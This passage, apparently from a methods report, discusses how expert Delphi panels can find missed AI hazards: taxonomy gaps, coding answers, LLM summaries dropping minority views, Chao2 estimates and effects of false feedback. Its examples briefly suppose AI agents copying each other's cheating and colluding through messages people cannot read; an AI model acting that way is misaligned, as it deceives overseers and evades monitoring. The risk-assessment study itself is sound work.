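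They also looked at technical AI conferences, while much of the research they cite on deskilling appeared elsewhere. A medical journal published a study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera, whose performance fell after continuous exposure to AI assistance. A conference on human-computer interaction published a survey of over 300 knowledge workers, in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. Chinese regulators have announced measures that include time limits and reminders for users. So other researchers and regulators are paying attention to deskilling and addiction, even if technical AI conferences neglect them.

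The repository's taxonomy also covers both hazards. "Overreliance and unsafe use" includes emotional dependence on AI. The description of "loss of human agency and autonomy" mentions people becoming "cognitively enfeebled", and a longer version explains that they may get worse at thinking critically if AI does it for them. Each category appears in about a third of the frameworks. Deskilling is not a novel hazard under the definition used here, although a panelist might reasonably think it is.

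But the taxonomy's categories are coarse. An early draft had a category called "Delegating essential decisions to AI, causing loss of skills, autonomy, or meaning". The final label, "loss of human agency and autonomy", omits skills. A panelist who reads only that label may rate the risk of governments handing decisions to machines, while another may rate the risk of a doctor losing the ability to spot tumors without help. Their ratings go into the same median even though the two hazards need different remedies. Regular practice without AI might help the doctor, but it would not help a government that cannot take back control.

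Lethal autonomous weapons also lost the separate category they had in the early draft and are now grouped with cyberattacks, other weapons and mass harm. Slattery and colleagues note that autonomous weapons may also fail or escape control, but they generally treat the risk as the result of deliberate human decisions. A panelist worried about a malfunction therefore has to rate a category that is mostly about misuse.

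Without broad categories, a panel would have to rate over a thousand items, many of them near-duplicates. A team can keep the 24 categories and still let panelists name the specific hazard they had in mind.

Some hazards may also be missed because they fall between research communities. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers from AI ethics, which often deals with injustice and present harms, and AI safety, which concentrates on what more capable systems might do. The researchers used a language model to judge how far each paper engaged with the other field, and classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. A paper on one technical problem may have no reason to discuss the other field, so this figure is less worrying than it sounds. The researchers argue that both fields can miss issues where they meet, but they did not count any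 such cases. The sensible response for a study team is to recruit from both fields.

### How a gap spreads to later studies

When several studies use the same taxonomy, they share its gaps. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used the repository's 24 categories to examine 684 US federal documents on AI. A language model recorded whether each document covered a risk well, briefly or not at all. The researchers then compared the results with ratings by Saeri and colleagues' panel, which had used the same categories to judge how vulnerable different sectors of the economy were.

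Security vulnerabilities came up in 332 documents. Multi-agent risks came up in nine, only one of which covered them well, and AI welfare came up in none. The earlier taxonomy, with 23 categories, had no category for multi-agent risks, so the researchers could not have reported that gap if they had used it.

For each sector and risk, the researchers convert the experts' vulnerability rating v from a scale of 1 to 5 into a number between 0 and 1, using (v − 1)/4. They then subtract the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. If experts give a sector the maximum rating of 5 for fraud, and 20% of the documents on fraud mention that sector, the difference is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. To get one score per sector, the researchers square the 24 differences, average the squares and take the square root.

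No document discusses AI welfare, so nothing is subtracted from the experts' ratings for it, which raises every sector's score. Hung and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without that category. A hazard that has no category, by contrast, doesn't affect the scores, even if governments ignore it completely.

A subtler problem is that coarse categories can hide narrower hazards. The mapping found 82 documents that cover overreliance and 64 that cover loss of human agency, but these totals don't show how many of them deal with deskilling.

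Using the same categories is still worthwhile because it let the researchers compare government documents with expert opinion. They warn that little coverage does not prove weak regulation, because general laws may apply to AI without mentioning it. But if neither a panel nor a review of government documents had a category for a hazard, its absence from both is weak evidence that it is unimportant. Teams that combine such studies should match categories by name rather than by number. In the repository, cyberattacks are category 4.2 and fraud is 4.3, while the federal mapping reverses these numbers.

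### Finding hazards outside the list

The easiest remedy is to add an "other" category with a required question, since panelists can easily skip an optional box. A team could ask, "Which harm worries you that none of these categories describes well?" Panelists could answer "none", but they couldn't leave the question blank. A second question could ask which category combines hazards that need different responses. This question is more likely to bring up deskilling, because someone who has read the descriptions carefully may decide that deskilling already has a category and leave it out of their first answer. The two questions take each panelist a few minutes, and the team also needs time to filter out answers that people wrote just to get to the next page.

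A more systematic approach is to start from the AI system and ask what could go wrong as its features change. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) borrows a method from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors go through aspects of a system, including its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what its surroundings allow it to do. They trace how each could lead to harm in society and also work backward from possible harms to their causes.

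A panel can use a simpler version, in which the team describes one system, such as an agent that writes software, and changes one thing about it at a time. The questions in this table are invented, but they lead to hazards described above.

| What changes | Question for panelists | A hazard it could bring up |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | What if 200 agents did this work together? | Cheating that spreads |
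| Origin of the agents | What if they had learned different customs? | Driving models that block an ambulance |
| Communication | What if they could send messages that people cannot read? | Hidden collusion |
| Length of use | What if people relied on the system for five years? | Deskilling |

Hammond and colleagues provide further prompts for systems with many agents. They list three kinds of failure (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven factors that contribute to them, including unequal information, network effects and selection pressures. Pairing each failure with each factor gives 21 combinations, which a panel could cover in an afternoon at ten minutes each. Many combinations will produce nothing useful. The method also depends on someone thinking of the right features to vary. A team that never considers the number of agents will miss multi-agent risks, just as the earlier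 taxonomy did.

Users and other affected people can identify hazards that experts have not experienced. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe research by Mohit Chandra and colleagues, who argued that existing taxonomies neglect psychological risks and built a new one from a survey of people's experiences. They also cite a study in which researchers read posts by users of Replika, a companion app, and interviewed some of them. The users said their AI friends were always available and made them less lonely, but could also be addictive.

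A study team could ask such people to write short scenarios instead of rating a list. A useful prompt might be "Describe how this system could work as intended and still leave you worse off." The team would then remove personal details and give the scenarios to the panel alongside the experts' suggestions.

Whom the team asks can affect which harms it hears about. According to one survey based mainly on Reddit posts, therapy and companionship were the most common uses of generative AI in 2025, but a report written with OpenAI found that practical guidance, writing and looking up information made up nearly 78% of ChatGPT use. People who post about their chatbots online may describe different harms from those who use one to draft emails.

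Users can also miss how AI is affecting them. In a trial with almost 1,000 consultants, those who had AI assistance did better on data science tasks. But they were worse at answering technical questions about their new skills and at recognizing the AI's limits, and they had more confidence in it. Deskilling is gradual, so someone who is losing a skill may well write a scenario about something else. Teachers, supervisors and patients might notice the loss sooner.

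Finally, testers can look for hazards by using the system. Most safety tests check for a known danger, such as help with building a weapon. In open-ended testing, people get time and access but no fixed list of harms, and they record whatever surprises them. They might give agents teammates, unfamiliar tools or conflicting instructions. They can then send a surprising result to the panel as a candidate hazard, with evidence that a questionnaire could not provide. These tests need skilled people, and finding nothing in a week is only weak evidence that there are no hazards. They are also less suited to hazards that develop slowly, such as people losing skills because they rely on a chatbot.

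A panel should not assume that AI companies already do this work. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies' plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had a systematic way to identify unknown risks, one of the most serious and widespread weaknesses the assessment found.

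## Merging the answers and estimating what is missing

The study team receives the panel's hazards as free text and has to turn them into a list that people can rate. A hazard that a panelist wrote down can get lost in this step. The answers also help the team estimate how many hazards nobody raised, because a panel that produces many hazards mentioned only once has probably missed others.

### From free text to a list

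Suppose a panelist writes, "Agents will learn to cheat by watching other agents, and nobody will know who is liable." The team first splits the answer in two because it names two hazards. It then codes each part with a short label and reuses that label wherever another panelist describes the same hazard. It merges similar labels into one entry and rewords the entry so everyone can understand it. It also drops answers that do not name a hazard, such as "we need more research".

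All of this takes judgment, and the coding instructions affect the result. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues, 2026) reprints the instructions given to five people who coded PhD students' survey answers. The coders had to reuse existing codes where they could before creating new ones, and then group the codes into themes. In their example, a student asks for lower tuition fees and more scholarships, especially for people from low-income backgrounds. A coder might give this answer three codes, including "financial support for low-income students", and put all three under the theme "Financial Accessibility". Anyone who reads only the theme can't tell that the student was thinking of people from low-income backgrounds.

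That is a sensible way to find out what students commonly ask for. On a risk panel, the same instructions would encourage coders to merge unusual hazards into existing entries.

### How the cheating agents disappear

The team could reasonably file the invented panel's cheating agents under misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals people didn't intend, or under multi-agent risks. Either way, the merged list would no longer show the hazard as a separate item.

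| Entry on the list | What a company might test | What the test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Whether an agent cheats when it works alone | Agents that start cheating after they see a teammate do it |
| Multi-agent risks | Whether agents get in each other's way or collude | Agents that copy a trick without any plan to cooperate |
| AI agents learn to cheat by watching other agents | Whether honest agents start cheating after a teammate gets away with it | Cheating that spreads by other routes, such as shared training data |

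As with deskilling, the ratings also become harder to interpret, because panelists who rate misalignment may have different hazards in mind.

A workable rule is to merge two answers only if the same test would detect both hazards and the same precaution would prevent both. "Agents copy each other's cheating" and "bad habits spread between models" might meet this rule. But if the second panelist meant that habits spread when companies train new models on the output of old ones, a test of agents working together would not detect the problem, and the answers should stay separate.

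Grouping hazards is safer than merging them. The team can put the cheating agents hazard under a "multi-agent risks" heading and still let the panel rate it separately. This gives panelists more to rate, but the invented panel's 60 hazards are still manageable.

### Keeping a record of every decision

The easiest safeguard is to keep an unedited copy of the original answers. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a system that analyzed 4,325 responses to a European Union consultation on consumer protection online. For every topic it found in a response, the system stored the exact passages that supported the finding. A panel with 150 mentions needs only a spreadsheet with one row per mention, listing the panelist's code number, the original words, the entry they went into and the reason.

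Two people should code the answers without seeing each other's work. Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026), in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, had three researchers independently code the same five passages from Danish interviews. On one passage, one researcher used three codes, another used two and the third used one. Such differences are normal and show a team which answers it needs to discuss.

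Coders often discuss such differences until they agree, as they did in *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education* (2026). On a risk panel, one coder may give way to the other for the same reasons that panelists give way to a majority. If either coder still thinks two answers describe different hazards, the team should keep both, because a wrong merge can lose a hazard and an unnecessary entry takes each panelist only a few seconds.

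Two coders could get a high agreement score while disagreeing completely about the cheating agents, so they also need to go through the single mentions one by one. Bergmann and colleagues used the Adjusted Rand Index, which measures how often both coders put a pair of answers together or both kept it apart. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance. But 150 mentions form 11,175 pairs, and any one mention is in only 149 of them, so a disagreement about it has little effect on the score.

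The team should also write down why it merged each pair of answers. The reason should be specific enough for a critic to dispute, such as "same cause, and the same test would find both" rather than just "similar". Nasa and colleagues recommend setting the rules for changing questionnaire items in advance and involving an independent methodologist, because a steering group's existing views can influence how it words items and which ones it keeps.

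Finally, the team can send the panelist who raised a hazard the new entry alongside the original words and ask, "What, if anything, did we leave out?" Using code numbers keeps the other panelists from knowing who wrote what. If each of the 30 single-mention hazards takes the team five minutes, the check takes two and a half hours. Some panelists will approve the wording without reading it carefully, but a direct question about their own hazard is harder to overlook than one changed line in a list of 60.

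### What language models do with rare answers

A team with thousands of answers may want a language model to sort or summarize them. The most thorough test of how this affects minority views is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which compared 18 models. For each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life, 1,000 people in the United States wrote their opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. The models summarized the opinions, and a separate model trained on human ratings scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

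Opinions from people who considered themselves a minority scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, whether or not the people who wrote them considered themselves a minority. These scored about 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. When the researchers picked opinions at random, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gaps.

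A gap of 0.08 is about as large as the 0.07 or so that separated the best and worst of the 18 models in overall score. The scoring model is a weak point because its scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's ratings, and it may itself have trouble with unusual opinions. The 18 models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The two ways of defining a minority picked out groups that overlapped by less than 10%. One person who used AI to help ferment kombucha did not report being in a minority, while another who wanted more data before judging tariffs did. A study team therefore has to find rare hazards by comparing panelists' answers, not by asking them whether their views are unusual.

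Models that sort answers into groups can have a similar problem. Jeldtoft and Yousef had a small model, Mistral 7B, group the codes from 291 interview passages. The model produced ten themes, while a researcher who analyzed the same passages produced 19. The model's largest theme held 148 codes, about a third of its total, while the researcher's largest held 54, about a seventh. The instructions may partly explain this, because the model was supposed to add a theme only for patterns that the existing themes did not cover. But the system also kept a separate pool of codes it could not place, and a study team should look there for novel hazards.

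Bergmann and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on 903 survey answers, and its coding came fairly close to that of human coders. Average agreement was 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for the broader themes. Only one person coded each question, though, so the study can't show whether two people would have agreed any better.

Other software leaves answers out. *In your own words* (2026) tested BERTopic, a program that groups texts by topic, on answers about people's identities. BERTopic classed 29% of the answers about race, 17% about gender and 30% about sexual orientation as "noise" and gave them no theme. The paper's own method kept every answer and marked the ones that did not strongly express any theme.

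A hazard that touches on several subjects can also be split across categories. In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a study of robots and their users, human analysts had a single theme for power dynamics, while the language model spread the same material over several categories. If three panelists worried about cheating that spreads, a model might file one answer under security, one under misalignment and one under teamwork, and nobody would notice that all three had the same concern.

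When a model merges the panel's answers, the wording of the prompt can affect whether minority views survive. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses a prompt for a "single, coherent consensus view" that respects the majority's decision but also includes substantive arguments from all valid opinions. Such a text can easily lose a hazard that only one panelist raised. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) found that standard AI summaries of conflicting historical accounts invented a consensus. When instructed to keep the disagreements, the model wrote summaries that were more neutral and better at preserving conflict and attributing claims to their sources.

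Another remedy is to use prompts based on frequencies, an approach that helps people reason about statistics. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) found that such prompts made opinion summaries fairer, especially with larger models. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) combines the opinions in a separate step instead of leaving that to the model that writes the summary. A study team could do the same by first counting the panelists behind each hazard and then asking for a summary that includes every hazard with its count.

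None of these studies used lists of AI hazards, so the size of the effect on a risk panel is unknown. A team can easily sort 150 mentions by hand and use a model to suggest matches the team may have missed. It will probably need the model to sort 15,000, but people should still read every mention the model leaves unplaced and a sample of those it merges.

### A Delphi study with an AI participant

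*The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) proposes giving AI a larger role. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the paper's tests, summarizes the published evidence and answers the questionnaire alongside a small panel of senior experts. A human facilitator with subject expertise checks the model's material, asks panelists to clarify their answers and interprets the results.

They tried this with six senior experts on endurance running. The questionnaire had 143 fixed statements and 36 "Other" items, where experts could propose alternatives and rate them. There was only one round, so the other experts could not rate a new proposal. The study reports consensus on 132 of the fixed statements (92.3%), a figure that excludes the "Other" items. It puts the remaining 11 statements in a "Divergent" category and describes what the experts disagreed about. A rare answer to a fixed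 statement is therefore more likely to appear in the results than a rare suggestion for a new one.

Speed and Metwally concluded that six experts were enough because the sixth added no new reasoning. The facilitator sorted the reasons into seven preset types, such as evidence, practical experience and feasibility, and also looked for new interpretations or conditions. This test may work for training advice, but it can't show that a list of hazards is complete, because a seventh expert could name a hazard that nobody else had named and support it with ordinary evidence.

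On a questionnaire about insomnia, Gemini agreed with the direction of an expert panel's answers on 19 of 20 items, but unlike the experts, it gave no reasons based on experience or practical constraints. *DOCKET* (2026) found something similar in comments on proposed US regulations. About 60% of the claims in AI-written comments were about procedure, compared with 16% in comments from people. Only 0.8% of the AI claims drew on experience. Asking a model to write as a labor union changed its stance but not the kinds of argument it used. An AI panelist can probably add well-documented hazards quickly, but it is a poor replacement for a nurse or teacher who has seen something go wrong.

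### Counting what two people both find

Software engineers have long had to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. They borrowed a method called capture-recapture from biologists, who catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

Suppose one inspector finds 24 defects, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second inspector found half of the first one's defects, so a reasonable guess is that the 20 defects on the second list are about half of the total, which should then be about 40. Together the inspectors found 32, so about eight remain unfound.

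The calculation assumes that the inspectors work independently, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains. If they trained together and tend to notice the same things, they might both find the same 16 defects. The estimated total would then fall to 30, with only two left to find, even though the actual number of defects has not changed.

More inspectors give a better estimate. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four as the minimum for a suitable result. The total is likely to be higher when many defects were found by only one inspector than when many were found by several. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies this idea to software that large groups of people test online. In its worked example, six batches of reports contain 12 different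 bugs, of which seven appear in only one batch and two appear in two. The method predicts 24 bugs in total, so the testers would have found half of them.

### Estimating the hazards nobody raised

A study team can treat panelists as inspectors and estimate what they missed. The invented panel produced 150 mentions of 60 hazards, of which 30 were each mentioned by only one panelist and 12 by two. The simplest estimate comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who needed to know how often code elements they had not yet seen would turn up when they were breaking German codes in the Second World War. They divided the number of elements seen exactly once by the total number of observations. For the panel, this gives 30/150, so about 20% of further mentions would be of new hazards.

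The 20 panelists named 30 hazards that only one person mentioned, an average of 1.5 each. Whichever panelist answered last would therefore have added 1.5 new hazards on average, and a 21st panelist should add about as many. Panelists made 7.5 mentions each on average, so about 20% of the 21st panelist's mentions should again be new. A more exact formula in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) gives 19%.

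The Good-Turing estimate doesn't show how many hazards are missing. The 1.5 could come from a few hazards that panelists name fairly often or from hundreds that they almost never name. The Chao2 estimate, which Anne Chao developed for counting animals and ecologists now use for counting species, provides a minimum:

estimated total = S + ((T − 1)/T) × Q₁²/(2Q₂)

S is the number of hazards on the list, T is the number of panelists, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of hazards that exactly one and exactly two panelists named. For the invented panel, the estimate is 60 + (19/20) × 30²/(2 × 12), or about 96 hazards, so the panel probably missed at least 36.

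The formula estimates how hard the single-mention hazards are to think of from the number of hazards that two people named. Chao and Colwell estimate the average chance that a panelist names a given single-mention hazard as 2Q₂/((T − 1)Q₁), which here is 24/570, or 4.2%. If the unseen hazards are equally hard to think of, there must be about 36 of them (1.5/0.042) for each new panelist to name 1.5 on average.

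But the unseen hazards are probably harder to think of, since none of the 20 panelists named them. If the chance were 2% instead of 4.2%, there would have to be 75 of them. This is why 96 is a lower bound. It is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the total of about 74 to 149. *Saved in translation?*, which applies the same approach to medieval literature, argues that a reliable lower bound is worth more than an inaccurate estimate of the exact number.

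Tests on simulated data mostly support this caution. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) compared many estimators, including Chao1, which is similar to Chao2 but uses counts of individuals. Simple estimators usually gave estimates that were too low, especially when the sample was small and many species were rare. Chao1 overestimated in one type of simulated population once the sample contained more than 40% of the population, so a study team should not treat its lower bound as a guarantee.

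### When the estimate goes wrong

Both estimates depend on the team counting the single mentions correctly. The following table shows how different coding decisions would change the invented panel's results.

| What the team does | Hazards on the list | Named by one panelist | Named by two | Share of further mentions that would be new | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes the answers correctly | 60 | 30 | 12 | 20% | 96 |
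| Merges 15 single-mention hazards into common ones | 45 | 15 | 12 | 10% | 54 |
| Splits six hazards that two people named into 12 | 66 | 42 | 6 | 28% | 206 |
| Deletes every single-mention hazard | 30 | 0 | 12 | 0% | 30 |

In the second row, the estimated total is lower than the number of hazards the panel raised. The third row shows that overestimates can be even further off. A team should keep doubtful answers separate when it makes the list, but this may lead it to overestimate how many hazards are missing. It can run the calculation with the doubtful answers merged and again with them separate, and publish both results.

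Biologists have the same difficulty because a mistake in reading DNA can look like a species that appears only once. They often delete such species before analyzing the data, but Schmitz and Rahmann warn that estimators based on single sightings then can't be used directly. On a risk panel, an answer from someone who misunderstood the question can likewise look like a hazard that only one person mentioned. The estimate counts distinct suggestions, and some of the missing 36 would turn out to be mistakes or trivial dangers.

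Chao2 also assumes that the panelists are a random and independent sample, which real panels are not. If all 20 trained at the same laboratory, their answers may overlap so much that the list contains few hazards that only one panelist named, and so looks nearly complete. At best, the estimate then covers hazards that people from that laboratory might name, and it gives almost no information about hazards that only a schoolteacher would notice.

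A starter list distorts the estimate in a different way. Suppose the team shows the panel 24 categories and all 20 panelists tick every one. If the team counts the ticks as mentions, it adds 480 mentions to the original 150. Even if the 30 single-mention hazards stay the same, the Good-Turing estimate falls from 20% to 30/630, or about 5%, although nobody has thought of anything new. The team should base the estimate only on answers that panelists gave before they saw a list or each other's suggestions.

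If the assumptions hold reasonably well, the team can also work out whether recruiting more people is worthwhile. By Chao and Colwell's formulas, 15 more panelists would bring the list from 60 hazards to about 80% of the estimated 96, and 32 more would bring it to 90%. The team would need about 155 more to expect no single-mention hazards. These panelist numbers are probably too low, because the estimate of 96 is a lower bound, and they assume that new panelists would be similar to the current ones. A team that can do only five more interviews would probably do better to choose people from fields the panel lacks.

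## Giving feedback between rounds

Once the merged list is ready, panelists rate each hazard, see a summary and rate it again. Suppose the panelist who raised the cheating agents gives that hazard a 9 on a scale from 1 to 9, and the median rating is 3. In the next round, the panelist might lower the rating because a colleague has found a flaw in the argument, or only because everyone else seems to think the answer is 3, and the published ratings would look the same either way.

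### What panelists can see

Feedback in the RAND experiments usually consisted of statistical summaries (Dalkey, *Experiments in Group Prediction*, 1968), but teams today have more options.

| Feedback | What panelists can learn | How it can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Median, often with the range of the middle half | Roughly where the panel stands | It hides small groups and gives everyone a target to move toward |
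| Full distribution of ratings | Whether the panel is split and whether anyone gave an extreme rating | Dissenters see how few they are and may give in |
| Reasons | Facts and arguments they had not considered | A persuasive reason can be wrong |
| Their own earlier answer | Whether they still agree with it | They may stick to it out of habit |

The median and the middle half of the ratings can leave out the rating that matters. If 19 panelists rate the cheating agents between 2 and 4 and one gives a 9, the summary is the same as if that person had given a 4. *The Delphi Technique* (Hsu and Sandford, 2007) cites a warning that answers sometimes cluster around two points. If ten panelists give a 2 and ten give an 8, the median is 5, even though nobody gave that rating.

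Many studies combine several kinds of feedback. In *(Con)Figuring out influence*, Rutkowski, Carayon and colleagues (2026) asked emergency clinicians what influences their decisions about where older patients should go next. Before the second survey, they emailed each clinician a summary of their own answers and the group's combined answers.

### Learning from a reason and yielding to a number

Panelists who see the group's answers may change their own because they treat those answers as evidence, or simply because they don't want to stand apart. Bolger and Wright concluded in *Improving the Delphi process* that both pressures remain in Delphi studies. They also warned that a panelist's confidence may signal status rather than expertise, so telling the panel how sure each member is may not help.

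Panelists are often right to move toward the group's median. If 19 people measure a room and get similar lengths, a twentieth who gets a very different one should suspect their own tape measure. But the median is weak evidence against a panelist who has studied a hazard for a year when the other 19 have each spent 15 seconds on it.

Asking people why they changed their answers gives some idea of how common each motive is. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020) did this in *'Vicarious thinking' was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, which covers three studies of what cancer trials should measure. Patients and health professionals could give a reason whenever a changed score crossed an important threshold, such as from "not important" to "critically important". They gave 2,298 reasons, most commonly time to reflect (482). Another 424 involved vicarious thinking (roughly, considering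 the question from somebody else's position), and people attributed 291 of these to seeing other participants' scores.

People can learn something from a score even without an explanation. A surgeon who sees that patients rate a side effect as critical learns what patients care about. On a panel of AI experts, a low median score for an unfamiliar hazard is harder to interpret, because some of the panelists who rated it may never have thought about the subject.

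Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, proposed a simple model of how people combine their own estimate with the group's:

new estimate = (c/n) × own estimate + ((n − c)/n) × group median

Here n is the number of people in the group and c is the number the person believes are less accurate. Suppose the panelist who gave the cheating agents a 9 thinks that 12 of the 20 know less about the subject. The new rating is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6. If the panelist thinks only four know less, it is 4.2. Under a rule that counts only ratings of 8 or 9, even the fairly confident panelist's rating no longer counts as support for keeping the hazard, although nobody has argued against it.

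The next example, also invented, shows why convergence and accuracy are different things. Five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 60.

| What happens | Estimates | Median | Mean | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 10, 20, 30, 60, 70 | 30 | 38 | 60 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the median | 20, 25, 30, 45, 50 | 30 | 34 | 30 |
| The two best-informed people hold firm and the rest move halfway | 20, 25, 30, 60, 70 | 30 | 41 | 50 |
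| Two people accept the reason behind the estimate of 60 | 10, 50, 55, 60, 70 | 55 | 49 | 60 |

In the second row, the gap halves but the mean gets worse, and the median is still 30 because nobody crosses the median by moving part of the way toward it. In the last row, the mean and median both improve a lot while the gap stays the same. A team that looked only at how closely the answers agreed would prefer the second row.

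### What happens when the feedback is false

In a 1971 study that Hsu and Sandford describe, Cyphert and Gant tested how far false feedback could move a panel's ratings. They chose a statement that the panelists had rated below average and gave them a made-up number as feedback. The panelists then rated the statement above average. Cyphert and Gant concluded that a Delphi study can mold opinion as well as collect it.

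A single statement is weak evidence, since its rating might have risen anyway, but other researchers got similar results. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975) found in an experiment that people changed their ratings after distorted feedback. OBrien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, cites three studies, probably including Cyphert and Gant's, in which the average answer moved toward fictitious feedback in the second round.

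A more careful experiment from the 1970s used US Air Force officers who were studying for a business degree. Two groups of 30 officers responded to 30 statements about matters of fact. Each group received false statistics on a different half of the statements, so the researchers could separate the effect of the false numbers from changes that would have happened anyway. The false feedback was highly successful at moving answers to the chosen values, and additional rounds made it more so.

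A similar experiment with other officers used questions about values. Its results suggest that false numbers also influence judgments that nobody can look up, such as those risk panels make. The false numbers also affected how far the answers converged and how stable they were. Hsu and Sandford report a proposal to use stability between rounds, instead of a percentage of agreement, to decide when a panel has reached consensus. That may be a better stopping rule, but stable answers can also be wrong.

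In *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, Tolon (2005) asked participants at Iowa State University to estimate the areas of irregular shapes. They had a background in mathematics, so they should have been able to resist misleading feedback. Between rounds they saw a deceptive group answer. Most tended to move toward it without good reason, and further rounds strengthened the effect. Their confidence in their answers also mostly rose, whereas the officers given false feedback became less confident overall. A team therefore can't rely on falling confidence as a warning that feedback is misleading people.

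The participants in these experiments may have been reasonable to follow the feedback, because someone who can't measure a shape exactly has some reason to trust others with the same training. Real study teams also send honest numbers, which are often worth following. But if a panel converges on a number whether or not it is right, the convergence isn't evidence that the number is right.

Some convergence may also be shallow. OBrien cites two studies in which convergence tended to fade as the time between rounds grew. If panelists had changed their answers because of a good argument, the change would probably have lasted longer, although people forget arguments too.

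### Why Delphi groups often do well anyway

In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi often does better than averaging the first answers, which it would not do if feedback only pulled people toward the middle. Delphi groups did better than statistical groups, which pool separate answers, in 12 studies, worse in two, and equally well in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one, and equally well in two. There was no consistent evidence that they beat other structured methods.

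In Dalkey's experiments, feedback usually made group estimates more accurate. A likely explanation is that people who know more hold firm while others move, which fits Helmer's observation about panelists without strong convictions. How much people changed their answers depended on how far they were from the true answer, which they had not been told, as well as from the median. If they had been following only the median, their distance from the truth should not have mattered.

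Gürçay and colleagues tested more directly whether talking helps. They asked students at the University of Pennsylvania 16 questions, such as what share of Americans have a pet and how tall the tallest building is. Some worked alone and answered each question twice. Others worked in groups of eight to ten. They gave a first estimate, saw each other's estimates and confidence, and exchanged typed messages for 90 seconds before answering again.

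Second thoughts alone did not make people significantly more accurate on any of the 16 questions. After group discussion, people improved significantly on 12, both when the researchers paid them for their own accuracy and when they paid them for the accuracy of the group's median. With group payment, answers moved closer together on 14 questions, so on at least two questions people converged without a significant improvement.

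Participants saw both reasons and numbers, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Other studies that Gürçay and colleagues summarize have mixed results. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) showed people only other participants' estimates or a summary of them, over five rounds, and found no gain in accuracy over people who received no feedback. In an experiment by Best (1974), a Delphi group that received reasons and statistics was more accurate than one that received statistics alone. But Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) found that either kind of feedback was better than none. Reasons probably help, but numbers alone may help too.

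Rowe and Wright also caution that the typical laboratory version of Delphi differs from the original idea in important ways, which makes the findings hard to generalize. The tested procedures have a good record of twelve wins to two, but it may not carry over to a panel that spends three months on AI hazards.

### When changing an answer improves it

In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) studied what makes people change their minds for the better. For the panel to become more accurate, those who start out wrong have to change more often than those who start out right.

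The researchers first collected yes-or-no forecasts and reasons from 30 people on questions such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. They then gave ten such questions to 252 other people, who answered each one, explained their answer and stated their confidence. Next, they showed each person between 6 and 18 of the earlier answers with reasons, always chosen so that two-thirds disagreed with that person, and let them revise their response.

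People rarely changed their answers. Even in the condition with the most changes, just over one answer in ten changed. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly balanced, so accuracy did not improve overall, and on one question the changes for the worse clearly outnumbered the others. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, but not to more accurate ones on balance. Low confidence did not make people more likely to change, although Bolger and colleagues mention an earlier study of football forecasts in which it did.

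The format of the question may explain much of why this differs from the experiments with false feedback, in which a staged majority moved hardly anyone. Someone who estimates an area can move a little toward the group, but someone who has answered "yes" has to abandon that answer to move at all. Ratings from 1 to 9 are closer to the estimates. A panelist can go from 9 to 7 without feeling that they have given in, but if the cut-off is 8, their rating is no longer counted.

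The researchers also point out that their task may have limited how much good arguments could help, because political events can turn out differently from what the best evidence suggested. Better arguments might lead to better answers when the answer depends more closely on the available evidence.

Panelists also have to read the arguments, and a large panel produces many. Belton, Wright and colleagues, in *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, used what appears to be the same experiment to test how much reading people could handle. Participants rated their workload at a median of 53 out of 100, close to typical scores for video games. Those in simulated groups of 19 did not feel significantly more burdened than those in groups of seven, and more than 80% of all participants rated their enjoyment above the middle of the scale.

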